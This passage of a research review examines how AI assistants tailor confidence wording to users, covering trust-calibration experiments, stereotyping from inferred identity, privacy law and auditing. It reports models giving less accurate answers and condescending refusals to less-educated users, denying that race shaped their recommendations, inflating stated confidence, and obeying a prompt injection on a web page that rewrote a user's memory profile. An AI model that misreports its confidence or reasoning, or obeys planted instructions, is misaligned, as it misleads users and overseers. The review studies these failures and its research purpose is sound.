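Moments of low trust are also hard to compare across groups. The explanations could change how much people trusted the AI on later problems, so the people who still reported low trust in one group may have differed from those in the other. And participants who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so the wait may account for some of the benefit.

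The AI showed the same confidence score whether trust was high or low, but its wording varied because counter-explanations often included phrases such as "it may be that". Participants could still see how confident the AI was from the 85% score beside these phrases. An assistant that expresses its confidence only in words would have to keep using the same word, such as "likely", and present the counter-argument separately. Otherwise, the extra hedges would make it sound less sure.

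It also matters where the explanation comes from. For the simulated AI, the researchers asked GPT-4o to argue convincingly for an answer even if it didn't believe the answer was right. An assistant that did this for a sceptic would be making the best case for its answer instead of giving its reasons. The Llama version is a better example for a real assistant because it drew its explanations from reasoning it had already produced.

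Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after they saw explanations, but their accuracy was no better than with the AI's prediction alone. A sceptic who accepts an answer after reading an explanation may be responding to how persuasive it sounds, so an assistant should check whether its explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

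### Guessing how much a user trusts the assistant

After every problem, participants in the trust experiments told the AI how much they trusted it. Few people would do this for an everyday assistant, so Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether the AI could work out how much users trusted it from the interaction itself. They set up five methods using 45 sessions and tested them on 30 others.

The table shows how closely each method's estimates followed the ratings, and how well it detected high and low trust. Detection is measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases that a method finds (recall) with the share of its detections that are correct (precision):

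F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect method scores 1. A method that finds half of the low-trust moments scores 0.5 if half of its reports are false alarms.

| Basis of the estimate | Correlation with reported trust | F1 for high trust | F1 for low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy on the last five problems | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| AI's accuracy minus the user's | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
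| Running average of the AI's successes and failures | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| The same average, weighted by the AI's confidence | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Regression model trained on changes in trust | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

No method scored above 0.5, even though the AI learned the correct answer after every problem. A real assistant would usually know less. It may never find out whether the museum was open, or what Ana would have guessed without its help.

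Ana's decisions are also an ambiguous sign of her trust, because she may reject an answer without distrusting the assistant. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants' odds of switching to a conflicting AI recommendation were about 42% lower for each extra point of confidence in their own answer. If Ana has just walked past the museum and seen that it was closed, she has good reason to ignore the assistant even if she trusts it.

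A wrong guess about a user's trust could make reliance worse. If the assistant mistakes a trusting user for a sceptic, it will add arguments for an answer the user was already too ready to accept. An assistant that also inflated its confidence for sceptics would mislead this user about how likely the answer is to be right.

*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) presents a method for indicating when a person should rely on the AI, using an algorithm that learns which choice works best in which circumstances. The researchers tested the method on data from earlier studies and left studying its effect on real users' behaviour and trust to future work.

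Asking users how much they trust the assistant is more reliable than guessing, and it had little effect on how people behaved in the experiment. Participants who rated their trust after each problem got 61.9% of their final decisions right, compared with 60.2% for those who didn't. An everyday assistant could ask occasionally, or let users say when an answer needs more support.

### How inflated confidence can deepen distrust

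Suppose the assistant knows that Ana discounts its stated confidence by 0.85 in log-odds. When it is 70% confident in an answer, it tells her 85%, and she ends up near 70%, as intended. But 30 in 100 of these answers are wrong, twice as many as a stated confidence of 85% implies.

The assistant says 85% when its confidence is 70%, to offset Ana's distrust. If she keeps a careful record, she will find that answers labelled 85% are right about 70% of the time. Her discount is now correct, so she has no reason to give it up. If the assistant had said 70% all along, she would have learned from the same record that she was discounting too much.

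She wouldn't need an especially long record to notice. Telling 70% from 85% takes about 37 checked answers (0.7 × 0.3 / 0.075²), compared with 84 to tell 70% from 60%.

The situation gets worse if the errors make Ana discount more than her record justifies. Suppose her discount grows to 1.35. She now takes 85% to mean about 60%, so the assistant has to say 90% to bring her back to 70%. If the errors at 90% then raise her discount to 2.10, the assistant has to say 95%.

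| Ana's discount in log-odds | What the assistant says to bring her to 70% | Errors this implies per 100 answers | Actual errors per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 85% | 15 | 30 |
| 1.35 | 90% | 10 | 30 |
| 2.10 | 95% | 5 | 30 |

The assistant's credence and accuracy stay the same throughout this example, but the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy keeps growing. The increases in Ana's discount are invented, and real users may respond differently to confident errors.

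Li and Steyvers found that people can learn to discount overconfidence about as much as they should. They showed 200 participants an AI's predictions about moving dots, along with only its stated confidence, and asked whether each prediction was right. Participants learned the truth after every answer. When the AI was overconfident, participants' accuracy at judging its predictions rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, and their baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9.

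Participants also became more sensitive to differences in the AI's confidence, so they learned to doubt its moderately confident predictions while accepting its most confident ones. By the fiftieth trial, their beliefs closely tracked the AI's real accuracy. These results suggest that if the assistant inflated its confidence, Ana would keep discounting it by about the right amount, rather than by more and more. But participants got immediate feedback on every prediction, which users of an everyday assistant rarely get.

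*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) found a more lasting loss of trust. Participants saw a simulated AI's answers and confidence scores, then bet up to 10 cents on whether each answer was right. One group saw ten normal answers, five wrong answers stated with 70–100% confidence, and then 45 more normal ones. On average, this group bet 5 cents and got 78% of its bets right, while people who had seen only normal answers bet 7 cents and got 89% right.

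People kept their bets low even after the AI's confidence became reliable again, so they were discounting it too much. This reaction would make the assistant in the example say 90% and then 95%. But the five errors in the study came in a row, whereas errors from inflated confidence would be scattered among right answers. When the researchers showed people only one confident error, the drop in bets was small enough to be due to chance.

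Right answers stated with low confidence reduced trust less than confident errors did. An assistant that understated its confidence to an over-trusting user might therefore lose less of that user's trust. But the user's results could still suffer, since participants earned about 5.2 cents per question with normal answers, 4.2 after a run of underconfident right answers and 4.0 after a run of confident errors.

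The assistant couldn't easily avoid the problem by admitting that it adjusts its stated confidence to the user's trust. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people who were helped to recognise an AI's miscalibration trusted it less. Average trust in an overconfident AI's confidence score was 4.18 with this help and 4.92 without it. For an underconfident AI, the figures were 4.26 and 4.91. A sceptic who learned that the assistant had raised its figures for her would probably react the same way.

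### Evidence for altering the displayed confidence

The main evidence for inflating stated confidence comes from Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They trained a model to predict how people respond to advice, then used it to choose how much to inflate an adviser's confidence. In four tasks, such as recognising sarcasm or identifying a city from a photograph, people made more accurate final decisions when they saw the inflated confidence.

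This probably worked because the advice was better than the participants' own judgement. In the data used to build the model, the advice was right about 80% of the time. People were right 64% to 73% of the time before seeing it, depending on the task, and 74% to 77% afterwards. They would have done better by always copying it, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. When an expert knows more than the assistant, the same exaggeration could make decisions worse.

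Participants also received no feedback on individual questions, so they couldn't tell when the adviser was confidently wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction with their own results, because the experiments had different designs and the earlier one didn't examine how miscalibration affects users over time. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users and say it is unsuitable for practical use.

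*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) also reports better decisions after adjusting a calibrated model's output, this time using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people distort probabilities. The adjustment is meant to correct for that distortion, not to overcome one user's distrust.

Stronger wording may not persuade someone who disagrees with the assistant. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people judged claims before and after reading an AI's response. Plainly worded responses changed people's minds more often than hedged ones, but responses with words such as "undoubtedly" did not change minds more often than hedged ones. Adding facts and citations also changed more minds. Since 94% of participants had at least moderate trust in AI, the study can't show how committed sceptics would respond.

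Experienced users may pay little attention to confidence scores. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 trivia players who received answers, scores and explanations from two AI teammates. Confidence scores drove only 2.2% of the players' revised answers, and those answers were right about half the time. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. The researchers didn't vary the explanations at random, so the better ones may have come with easier questions. Still, the result gives little support to inflating the score.

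The most recent case for altering stated confidence is that it may help people learn to judge their own certainty. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the chance that images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. They then practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time. One group saw confidence figures that understated the AI's accuracy, another saw accurate figures, and a third saw only its answers. When participants later worked without the AI, only the first group's calibration had improved, with its error down by about a third.

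These novices had started out far too sure of themselves. The cautious figures made them less extreme overall, but they didn't learn which cells were harder to judge. Everyone in a group saw the same kind of display, so the experiment didn't test adapting it to each person, though the researchers suggest trying this. They also say their finding "does not license covertly misreporting model uncertainty". They recommend keeping the model's calibrated probability available and being open about any altered figure used for teaching.

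## What does guessing about the user cost in stereotyping and privacy?

Asking Ana how she reads "likely" takes a moment of her time, so an assistant might instead guess from her name, her spelling or the job she mentions. But the guess may be wrong, and it can change far more than the confidence wording, because a language model bases its whole answer on everything in the conversation.

### From a cue to a category to an answer

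Suppose that before asking about the museum, Ben mentions that he volunteers at a Polish community centre. The assistant infers that he is Polish and answers as it thinks a Polish user would prefer. Ben never said he was Polish, and he may not be.

An assistant with a memory may write down a guess about a user, such as "Ben is Polish", and read it again in later conversations. An assistant without a memory may still make the guess, but it exists only in the numbers the model computes while it processes the text. This second kind of guess can form without any developer designing it, and Ben can't see it.

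Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, looked for these hidden guesses in three small open models. They simulated 14,000 conversations in which a user introduced themselves, sometimes stating their age, gender, race or social class, and then asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. In some conversations, the topic was stereotypically associated with a particular group. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier run on a model's internal state, to detect which group the model had placed the user in.

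When users of Google's Gemma 2 didn't state their race but talked about things like miso soup, the probe classed them as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Even when users told Gemma they were white, if they then raised topics associated with another race, the probe classed them as that race more often than as white.

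A probe shows what information a researcher can extract from a model, but not whether the model uses it. The models' answers are some evidence that they did use it. After a conversation full of stereotypically Asian topics, Llama wrote a story about the user visiting a festival of "my culture" and filled it with Korean street food and K-pop.

*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such guesses affect advice about important decisions. The researchers sent 120,000 artificial requests for university or neighbourhood recommendations to seven commercial and open models. Some requests stated the user's race, some mentioned something associated with a racial group, and some used features of a dialect. The researchers then looked up what share of the students or residents in each recommended place were of the user's race.

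That share rose most when users stated their race, and it also rose when they only mentioned something associated with their race. Dialect had at most a slight effect on the share, but it did change the reasons the models gave. Although all the users described the same worries about cost, the models stressed lenient admissions more to users writing in a Hispanic dialect and part-time work more to users writing in a Black dialect.

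A student who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" may well want advice that takes race into account, but one who mentions a volunteering job probably hasn't asked for it, so Kantharuban and colleagues treat the two cases differently.

Neither study measured confidence wording, and both tested models that developers have since replaced. But the cues that changed a university recommendation are also present when a model chooses between "likely" and "very likely". A developer who wants one wording for everyone therefore can't rely on leaving out a tailoring feature, because the model may still vary its wording with the user's apparent identity.

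### Worse answers for some users

A guess about the user can also make the answer less accurate. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on multiple-choice questions, each with a short biography of the person asking. The biographies differed in the user's education, English proficiency and country. Of the questions, 817 tested whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 1,000 came from science exams.

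On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were all significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers than when the prompt included no biography. On the science questions, the drop was smaller, and for GPT-4 it could have been due to chance. Claude also refused almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% without a biography. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44% of its refusals to less educated users.

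Claude worded some refusals as a lack of confidence. In one, it wrote, "I don't think I can provide a confident answer to this question," and explained that the subject seemed outside the user's life experience. The user's schooling is no reason to be less sure of a fact about science. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report that Claude gave other users the right answers to questions it refused to answer for these users, so such a reply can understate the model's confidence. They counted refusals and right answers but not hedges, so their results don't show how often Claude understated its confidence when it did answer.

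The biographies were exaggerated, and few people include one with each question, but an assistant with a memory does something similar when it adds stored facts about the user to every new question. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 15 models, using a standard test of emotional understanding. A typical question asks how Kevin will feel about an unexpected promotion. The right answer doesn't depend on who is asking, and the researchers removed nine questions where it might.

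In one study, researchers tested 15 models with a profile of either a privileged or a disadvantaged user in memory. The profiles significantly changed the accuracy of 11 models, nearly always for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 90.9% of answers right with no profile, 80.1% with a privileged user and 77.4% with a disadvantaged one. Six models did significantly better for privileged users, and one small model did better for disadvantaged users.

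Claude's scores for the two kinds of user differed by less than three points, but having any profile lowered its score by more than ten. So most of the drop didn't come from favouring privileged users. Irrelevant personal details seem to have interfered with its answers, which would happen even if an assistant treated every group alike. If a profile makes an assistant's answers worse without changing how sure it sounds, the profile also makes it overconfident.

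### Fewer numbers for anxious patients

The closest evidence on the language of probability comes from medicine. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) asked four chatbots, as patients might, what words such as "rare" and "likely" meant. Some questions sounded anxious, and some concerned a more severe condition.

The chatbots often explained the word without giving any number. The odds of leaving out the number were 4.6 times as high for anxious questions as for calm ones, and 3.3 times as high for severe conditions as for mild ones. The table shows how often each chatbot gave no number. The figures for calm questions are calculated from the published averages, assuming that half of the questions were anxious.

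| Chatbot | No number, calm question | No number, anxious question |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 89% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 92% | 94% |
| Grok 2.0 | 61% | 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% | 43% |

Anxious users also got answers that were 69% longer and slightly easier to read, which some of them may have welcomed. But patients in earlier research preferred numbers, and a worried person needs a number to check whether they have understood "rare". If Ana sounds anxious and asks what "likely" means, the assistant should still tell her it means 70%.

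In a second experiment, Jackson and colleagues required the chatbots to give a number. For 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and word, the number changed significantly with the user's anxiety or the severity of the condition. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because severity is part of the question and people's readings of a word also depend on what it describes. The published count doesn't separate changes due to severity from changes due to anxiety alone.

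The chatbots in this study were explaining someone else's words rather than choosing words to express their own confidence. They date from March 2025, so the percentages are outdated. The study still shows that users' tone can affect what they learn about a probability, even when they ask for it directly.

### What a stored trait does to later answers

Chatbots increasingly remember such traits. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) notes that ChatGPT's memory can store a user's name and that a rival, Pi, asks every user for a first name. Models associate names with gender and ethnicity, so a difference in treatment too slight for any single user to notice may reinforce a stereotype across hundreds of millions of users.

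*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) is the most recent test of how an assistant's notes about a user affect its answers, and it includes several 2026 models. Cahyono wrote 100 everyday scenarios with the help of AI models. In one, the assistant is told that the user has a portable generator and an attached garage, and the user asks where to put the generator to keep it out of the rain. A good answer has to warn about carbon monoxide. Each scenario stayed the same while the notes changed, so any consistent difference in the answers came from the notes.

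The table shows the share of answers that left out at least one critical fact. The irrelevant notes are a control, since any extra text might distract a model.

| Model | No notes about traits | Irrelevant notes | "Anxious" and "not good with numbers" | "Prefers short, simple answers" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 28% | 38% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 6% | 18% | 23% |
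| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 14% | 19% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 7% | 10% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 5% | 12% | 14% |

Unlike the user who prefers short answers, the anxious user hasn't asked for anything. Yet three of the five models left out critical facts significantly more often when given notes about the user's anxiety than when given irrelevant notes. DeepSeek's written reasoning suggests that the omissions were a response to the user. It included a decision to leave out specific information because of the user in 61–78% of cases with notes about anxiety, compared with 1% without them.

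Expertise had little effect. When the notes said the user worked in a relevant profession, no model gave more complete answers, and GPT-6 Luna's omissions rose from 4% to 10%.

The models also turned passing remarks into lasting traits. In another condition, a user who was organising a garage or planning a menu said that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. The models recorded this in 78–100% of their notes. One model wrote that the user "gets anxious easily", a general claim based on one remark. The remark affected later answers less than it affected the notes. Only DeepSeek clearly left out more than it did in the same conversation without the remark.

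Someone other than the user can also write to the user's profile. Cahyono asked models to summarise a web page containing a line that told AI assistants the user wanted very short answers and no warnings. Gemini and DeepSeek saved this as the user's preference every time. Afterwards, 93% of Gemini's answers and 84% of DeepSeek's left out a critical fact. When asked about a generator, Gemini answered only "Under an eave or awning." GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 were unaffected, so the problem is avoidable.

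The benchmark checked answers for missing facts but didn't check for missing hedges. A hedge is a kind of caveat, though, and a model that drops a carbon monoxide warning to suit a user's profile could easily drop "probably" too. Ana would then get a "yes" about the museum with no hedge, because of a note she has never seen.

One remedy worked fairly well. The model first listed the points the user needed to know, without seeing the personality notes, and then wrote a simple answer that had to include them. For an anxious user who liked brevity and asked for a simple answer, this cut DeepSeek's omissions from 47% to 19% and Gemini's from 68% to 44%. Similarly, an assistant could decide how confident it is before it sees the user's profile, and use the profile only to choose the wording. Nobody seems to have tested this yet.

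These figures call for some caution. An AI model wrote the scenarios, two others judged the answers, and no doctor or lawyer checked what counted as critical. When another model played the user and made a plan based on the answers, its plans were harmful or uninformed about as often with planted notes as with neutral ones. That model may have filled gaps in the answers from its own knowledge, which some human readers couldn't do.

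Users may not value this kind of tailoring much. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged answers to their own questions, some generated using their stored memories and some without. They didn't consistently prefer the answers that used their memories, and they liked heavier personalisation less. Automatic evaluators favoured the personalised answers more often than people did, so a developer who relies on them would overestimate how much tailoring users want.

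### Wrong guesses and right ones

Some of the harm comes from wrong guesses, which are common when few users belong to the category. Suppose 10 in 100 users learned English as a second language. The assistant recognises 85% of them but mistakes 15% of native speakers for non-native ones. On average, it labels 22 users in 100 as non-native, 8.5 correctly and 13.5 wrongly, so only 39% of those labels are right. An assistant that classifies 85% of people correctly can therefore still be wrong about most of the people it treats differently.

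Users can fix a wrong guess if they know about it. Neplenbroek and colleagues could also correct guesses inside their three models, where replacing a guess was easier than stopping the model from guessing. Pushing the internal state towards the group the user had stated worked well in all three. When the user had stated nothing, the researchers pushed towards "no information" instead, and the models' stories and recommendations mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

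A correct guess can also do harm. Suppose Ana did learn English as an adult, as the assistant guessed. She may still read "likely" exactly as native speakers do, in which case the assistant would be wrong to conclude from her background that she reads it differently.

The refusals that Poole-Dayan and colleagues collected are a harsher case. The biography stated the user's education, so the model was not mistaken about it, but it still had no good reason to withhold an answer that it gave to others. More accurate guessing or a button for correcting the profile would not have helped that user, because the fault was in treating schooling as relevant to the question.

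Training can reduce this sort of influence, but it can also make a model worse at following instructions. Fang and colleagues trained two small models on examples that rewarded correct answers and an explicit statement that the user's background was irrelevant. Before training, one model's accuracy was 5.5 points higher for privileged users; afterwards, it was 2.3 points lower for them. That model's score for following instructions also fell from 59.5% to 55.4%, perhaps because it had learned to ignore some things that users did want it to consider.

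### How much each kind of tailoring needs to know

The privacy risk depends mostly on what information the assistant uses to choose its words. To tailor its wording to Ana individually, it needs to know how she interprets a few phrases. It can reduce this to one or two numbers, such as how far her interpretations differ from the average, and then delete the conversations it used. To tailor its wording to a group she belongs to, it needs facts about her life that could embarrass or endanger her if they leaked.

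| Basis for the wording | What the assistant must keep | What it could reveal about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the conversation | Nothing | Nothing beyond the message itself |
| Her own readings | One or two numbers | How she interprets "likely" |
| Her ranking of phrases | A short list | Some of her habits of speech |
| A profession she states | One fact | Her job, perhaps her employer |
| Nationality or education inferred from her writing | A guess, and perhaps the text behind it | Her origins or social class |
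| Trust inferred from her behaviour | A record of which advice she followed | Her decisions about health, money or travel |

A phrase ranking reveals little about a user, but it isn't anonymous. In the Maryland experiment, most of the phrases students chose appeared on only one student's list. Anyone who obtained such a list could probably match it to the student's other writing. An assistant can avoid this by offering a fixed set of phrases, or by storing only the numbers it calculates from the list.

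Adjusting the wording to how much a user trusts the assistant requires the most intrusive data. To learn whether Ana discounts its answers, the assistant has to track whether she acts on them, for example by taking the medicine or going to see the lawyer. That record reveals far more about her than her trust in an assistant.

An assistant can infer traits without asking about them, so users may not realise that they have supplied any data. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Beyond Memorization* that language models could infer personal attributes from ordinary text at a scale nobody had achieved before. Removing identifying details from the text, the usual way to protect its author, was not an effective defence, since a turn of phrase can still reveal a person's city after they delete its name. The models' safety training was not an effective defence either.

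They also considered a chatbot that draws out personal information through harmless-looking questions. An assistant that asks users how they interpret its confidence words could do the same. "What chance did you think I meant?" is a safe question about a museum, but if the subject is a drug's side effects, Ana could also reveal why she is taking the drug. The assistant could ask only about harmless subjects, but she might interpret the same words differently when they are about medicine.

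The 2023 models are long out of date, but there is no reason to expect newer ones to be worse at inferring traits. Still, a model that can infer a trait from a long history of posts may not be able to infer it from one question about opening hours. The assistant would know most about its heaviest users, and with them it also has the best chance to learn how they actually interpret its confidence wording instead of guessing from their traits.

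### Showing users what the assistant thinks of them

Users can't object to a guess they don't know about, and asking the assistant is an unreliable way to find out. In the test by Neplenbroek and colleagues, users who hadn't stated their race or gender asked the models what it was. At most 2% of the replies named the stereotyped group, even where the probe detected that group in nearly every conversation.

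Kantharuban and colleagues followed up each recommendation by asking the model whether the user's race had influenced it. The answers rarely acknowledged any influence unless the user had stated their race, and the denials were often wrong. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers denied that race had affected its recommendations for Black users, the recommended neighbourhoods were on average 17.1% Black, compared with 12.5% for users who gave no hint of their race. If the denials were true, there should be no gap. The gap is smaller than for users who stated their race because the denials came mainly from requests with subtle cues.

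A display that reads the model's internal state doesn't rely on the model's own reports about itself. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built one for an open model in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. It showed the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and social class, updating them during the conversation. Users could change an estimate and see how the answers changed. They appreciated the dashboard, which helped them notice biased behaviour and feel more in control.

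However, the dashboard may not show exactly what the model has inferred about the user. Its probes were trained on conversations that another language model wrote to suit each kind of user. Neplenbroek and colleagues point out that these conversations mostly conveyed the user's identity through stereotypes, which makes it impossible to separate the model's inferences about the user from the stereotypes in the text. A reading of "female, 80%" might reflect only that the user mentioned dressmaking.

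For confidence wording, the display could be much simpler. An assistant that stores how Ana interprets confidence words could show her a line such as "You take 'likely' to mean about 60%", with a button to change or delete it. She can judge whether that is true more easily than she could judge a label such as "low trust" or "novice", which might reasonably offend her.

### What European law protects

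The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, preferences, reliability or behaviour. An assistant that estimates Ana's education or trust to choose its words fits this definition. One that stores how she reads "likely" probably does too, since it uses data about her to predict her behaviour. Profiling isn't illegal in itself, but the company needs a legal basis for it, must limit the data to what the purpose requires, and must give Ana a copy of the data if she asks.

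Asking fits the data minimisation rule better than guessing does. If one number from Ana works better than her nationality, a company would struggle to argue that it needs her nationality for this purpose.

The rules are stricter for data that reveals traits such as a person's ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. A company may process such data only under specific conditions, such as with the person's explicit consent. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice decided in case C-184/20 that these rules also cover data that reveals such a trait only indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required some people to declare their interests on a public website. A declaration could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which readers could infer the person's sexual orientation.

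An assistant that infers ethnic origin from a name, or an anxiety disorder from worried messages, is a more direct example of what the court had in mind than the Lithuanian website was. The list of protected traits doesn't include nationality or education, but a guess about nationality can amount to a guess about ethnic origin. The ruling leaves a hard question open, because almost any long conversation could reveal something sensitive to a capable model. A company can reasonably say that it doesn't process Ana's ethnic origin if it never tries to infer it. That argument is weaker once the assistant has a "cultural background" field that determines how it words its answers.

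The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but choosing between "likely" and "very likely" when stating a museum's opening hours is surely not such a decision.

### The cost of being far from average

Uniform wording will still mislead some users. Suppose the average user reads a phrase as 70%, and readings vary as much in log-odds as the quiz found for "likely". If half of that variance comes from lasting personal differences that follow a bell curve, one user in 20 will typically read the phrase as below 53% or above 83%. Each of these users will repeatedly misunderstand the assistant in the same direction, and a population-level rule can't correct that.

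The average may also suit some groups better than others. Kantharuban and colleagues found that recommendations for users who gave no hint of their race were already close to those for White users. Users of other races had to reveal more about themselves to get recommendations that fitted them equally well. Leaving out the cues removed the stereotypes, but the default recommendations still suited White users best.

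A confidence lexicon could have the same flaw, since most participants in Kucharski's quiz were native English speakers and its averages mostly reflect their answers. But the groups the quiz covered well differed so little that guessing a user's group would identify very few of the people who are far from the average.

Because a shared wording is unfair, the assistant has good reason to learn how Ana reads the words, but little reason to guess where she comes from. It would have to offer everyone the same short question, because waiting for unusual readers to come forward would leave the work to the people it already serves worst, most of whom don't know that they are unusual.

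## Can anyone check an assistant whose wording varies by user?

If an assistant uses one wording for everyone, an auditor can check it without knowing anything about its users. The auditor gathers all the answers marked "likely" and compares the share that were right with the probability the lexicon gives for the word. If the lexicon defines "likely" as 70% and 71 out of 100 such answers were right, the assistant passes. A result of 66 or 74 would be fine too, because the share in a sample of that size typically varies by about 4.6 points through chance alone.

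### Scoring words against outcomes

The check requires a number for each phrase. A published table is the easiest source, though its values are rough. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* lists "quite likely" at 72% and "somewhat likely" at 59%, but its table combines studies that used different methods, including one whose participants rated phrases from 1 to 7.

In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012), Lehner, Michelson and colleagues used readers instead of a table to turn wording into probabilities. They took 14 political forecasting documents, including two declassified American intelligence estimates, and listed the 237 events they predicted. Readers wrote down the probability they thought the document gave each event, regardless of their own views, and the researchers averaged the answers. Other people, who saw neither the documents nor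 these probabilities, then judged whether each event had happened, and settled 187 of them.

Readers gave 34 events a probability of about 80%, and 29 of those happened. Of the 29 events they put at about 70%, 17 happened. Over the whole scale, the share of events that happened differed from the readers' probability by 11 percentage points on average. Calibration was about as good as in two earlier bodies of research where political analysts gave numbers directly, so turning words into numbers this way doesn't seem to distort the measurement.

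Lehner and colleagues also found that how accurate forecasts look depends on the score used. The average gap between a forecast and its outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0, was 0.356. That looks poor when always saying 50% scores 0.5, but the documents left out easy predictions, which makes a low score harder to get. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who published only forecasts of 75% would score 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. Similarly, an assistant hedges mainly when it is unsure, so its 70% answers would have an average error of 0.42 even with perfect calibration. An auditor should therefore judge hedged answers by calibration rather than by average error.

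The average also hid differences between readers. Of the three people who read all 14 documents, one gave the events an average probability of 71% and another gave them 62%. The method therefore measures how well calibrated a document is for an average reader, which is reasonable when everyone gets the same text.

Language models could replace the readers at little cost. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* used three small models to rate how confident a sentence sounds, with instructions to ignore whether it was true. But Petridis and colleagues found that models give most phrases a higher probability than people do, so an auditor who relied on models could wrongly conclude that an assistant was overconfident.

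An auditor can also check worded confidence without assigning numbers to the words. Ulmer and colleagues scored it with Yule's Y, which measures how strongly two yes-or-no facts go together, such as whether an answer sounds sure and whether it is right. A high score means that surer wording goes with better answers, but the auditor can't tell from it whether "likely" means 70%.

### What the pooled figure hides

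Suppose the assistant tailors its wording perfectly to two users, saying "likely" to Ana when its credence is 60% and to Ben when it is 80%. An auditor collects 100 "likely" answers from each user and finds that 60 of Ana's and 80 of Ben's were right. Together, 140 of the 200 answers were right, or 70%, which is the same rate that a lexicon for the average reader would give.

| What the assistant does | Ana's "likely" answers that are right | Ben's "likely" answers that are right | Pooled figure |
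|---|---|---|---|
| Uses one rule for both | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Tailors correctly | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Mixes up the two users | 80% | 60% | 70% |

The mix-up in the last row leaves both users 20 points from the truth, twice the error they'd have with the shared word, yet the pooled figure is still perfect. The pooled figure can also change when the assistant hasn't. If the assistant tailors its wording correctly and Ben starts asking three times as many questions as Ana, the figure rises to 75%.

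The obvious solution is to check Ana and Ben separately, but this takes a lot of answers. The number needed from each user is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. A z₁ of 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the rates are really equal (5% significance), and a z₂ of 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of noticing a real difference (80% power). For rates of 60% and 80%,

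n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.2² = 78.4,

so the auditor needs 79 "likely" answers from each user, all with known outcomes. To tell 70% from 80% takes about 290 each.

In July 2025, the average ChatGPT user asked for information or advice about 13 times a week. If one in ten answers said "likely", collecting 79 such answers from one user would take more than a year, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model. The auditor would also have to find out which answers were right, which isn't always possible. Even when two raters in the forecasting study both gave a verdict on an event, they agreed only 79% of the time.

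With enough users, an auditor can detect that a word's meaning varies between them without having 79 answers from any one user. The auditor checks two "likely" answers from each user. If the assistant is right 70% of the time for everyone, both answers will be right or both wrong for 58% of users (0.7² + 0.3²). If it is right 60% of the time for half of the users and 80% for the other half, this will happen for 60% of users. Detecting that two-point difference takes about 4,800 users. But the test gives the same result whether the assistant has matched the rules to the right users or mixed them up, and the variation could also occur because some users ask about subjects on which the assistant is overconfident.

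An auditor who knows each user's lexicon can pool answers again. Ana's "very likely" and Ben's "fairly likely" both mean 70%, so the auditor can group those answers. However, the lexicons are part of the user model, which normally only the company has.

### Tailoring or flattery?

An outsider who can't see the user model sees only that Ana gets one phrase and Ben another, and can't tell whether the assistant is translating the same credence for both readers or agreeing with what each already thinks.

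Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, offer a way to measure such agreement from the outside. Two language models judge how strongly a user's message supports a claim and how strongly the assistant's reply does. The judges express both as the price at which a bet on the claim would be fair to someone who talked that way. For each of 349 claims, the researchers then fit the line

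log-odds of the reply = α + β × log-odds of the user's message.

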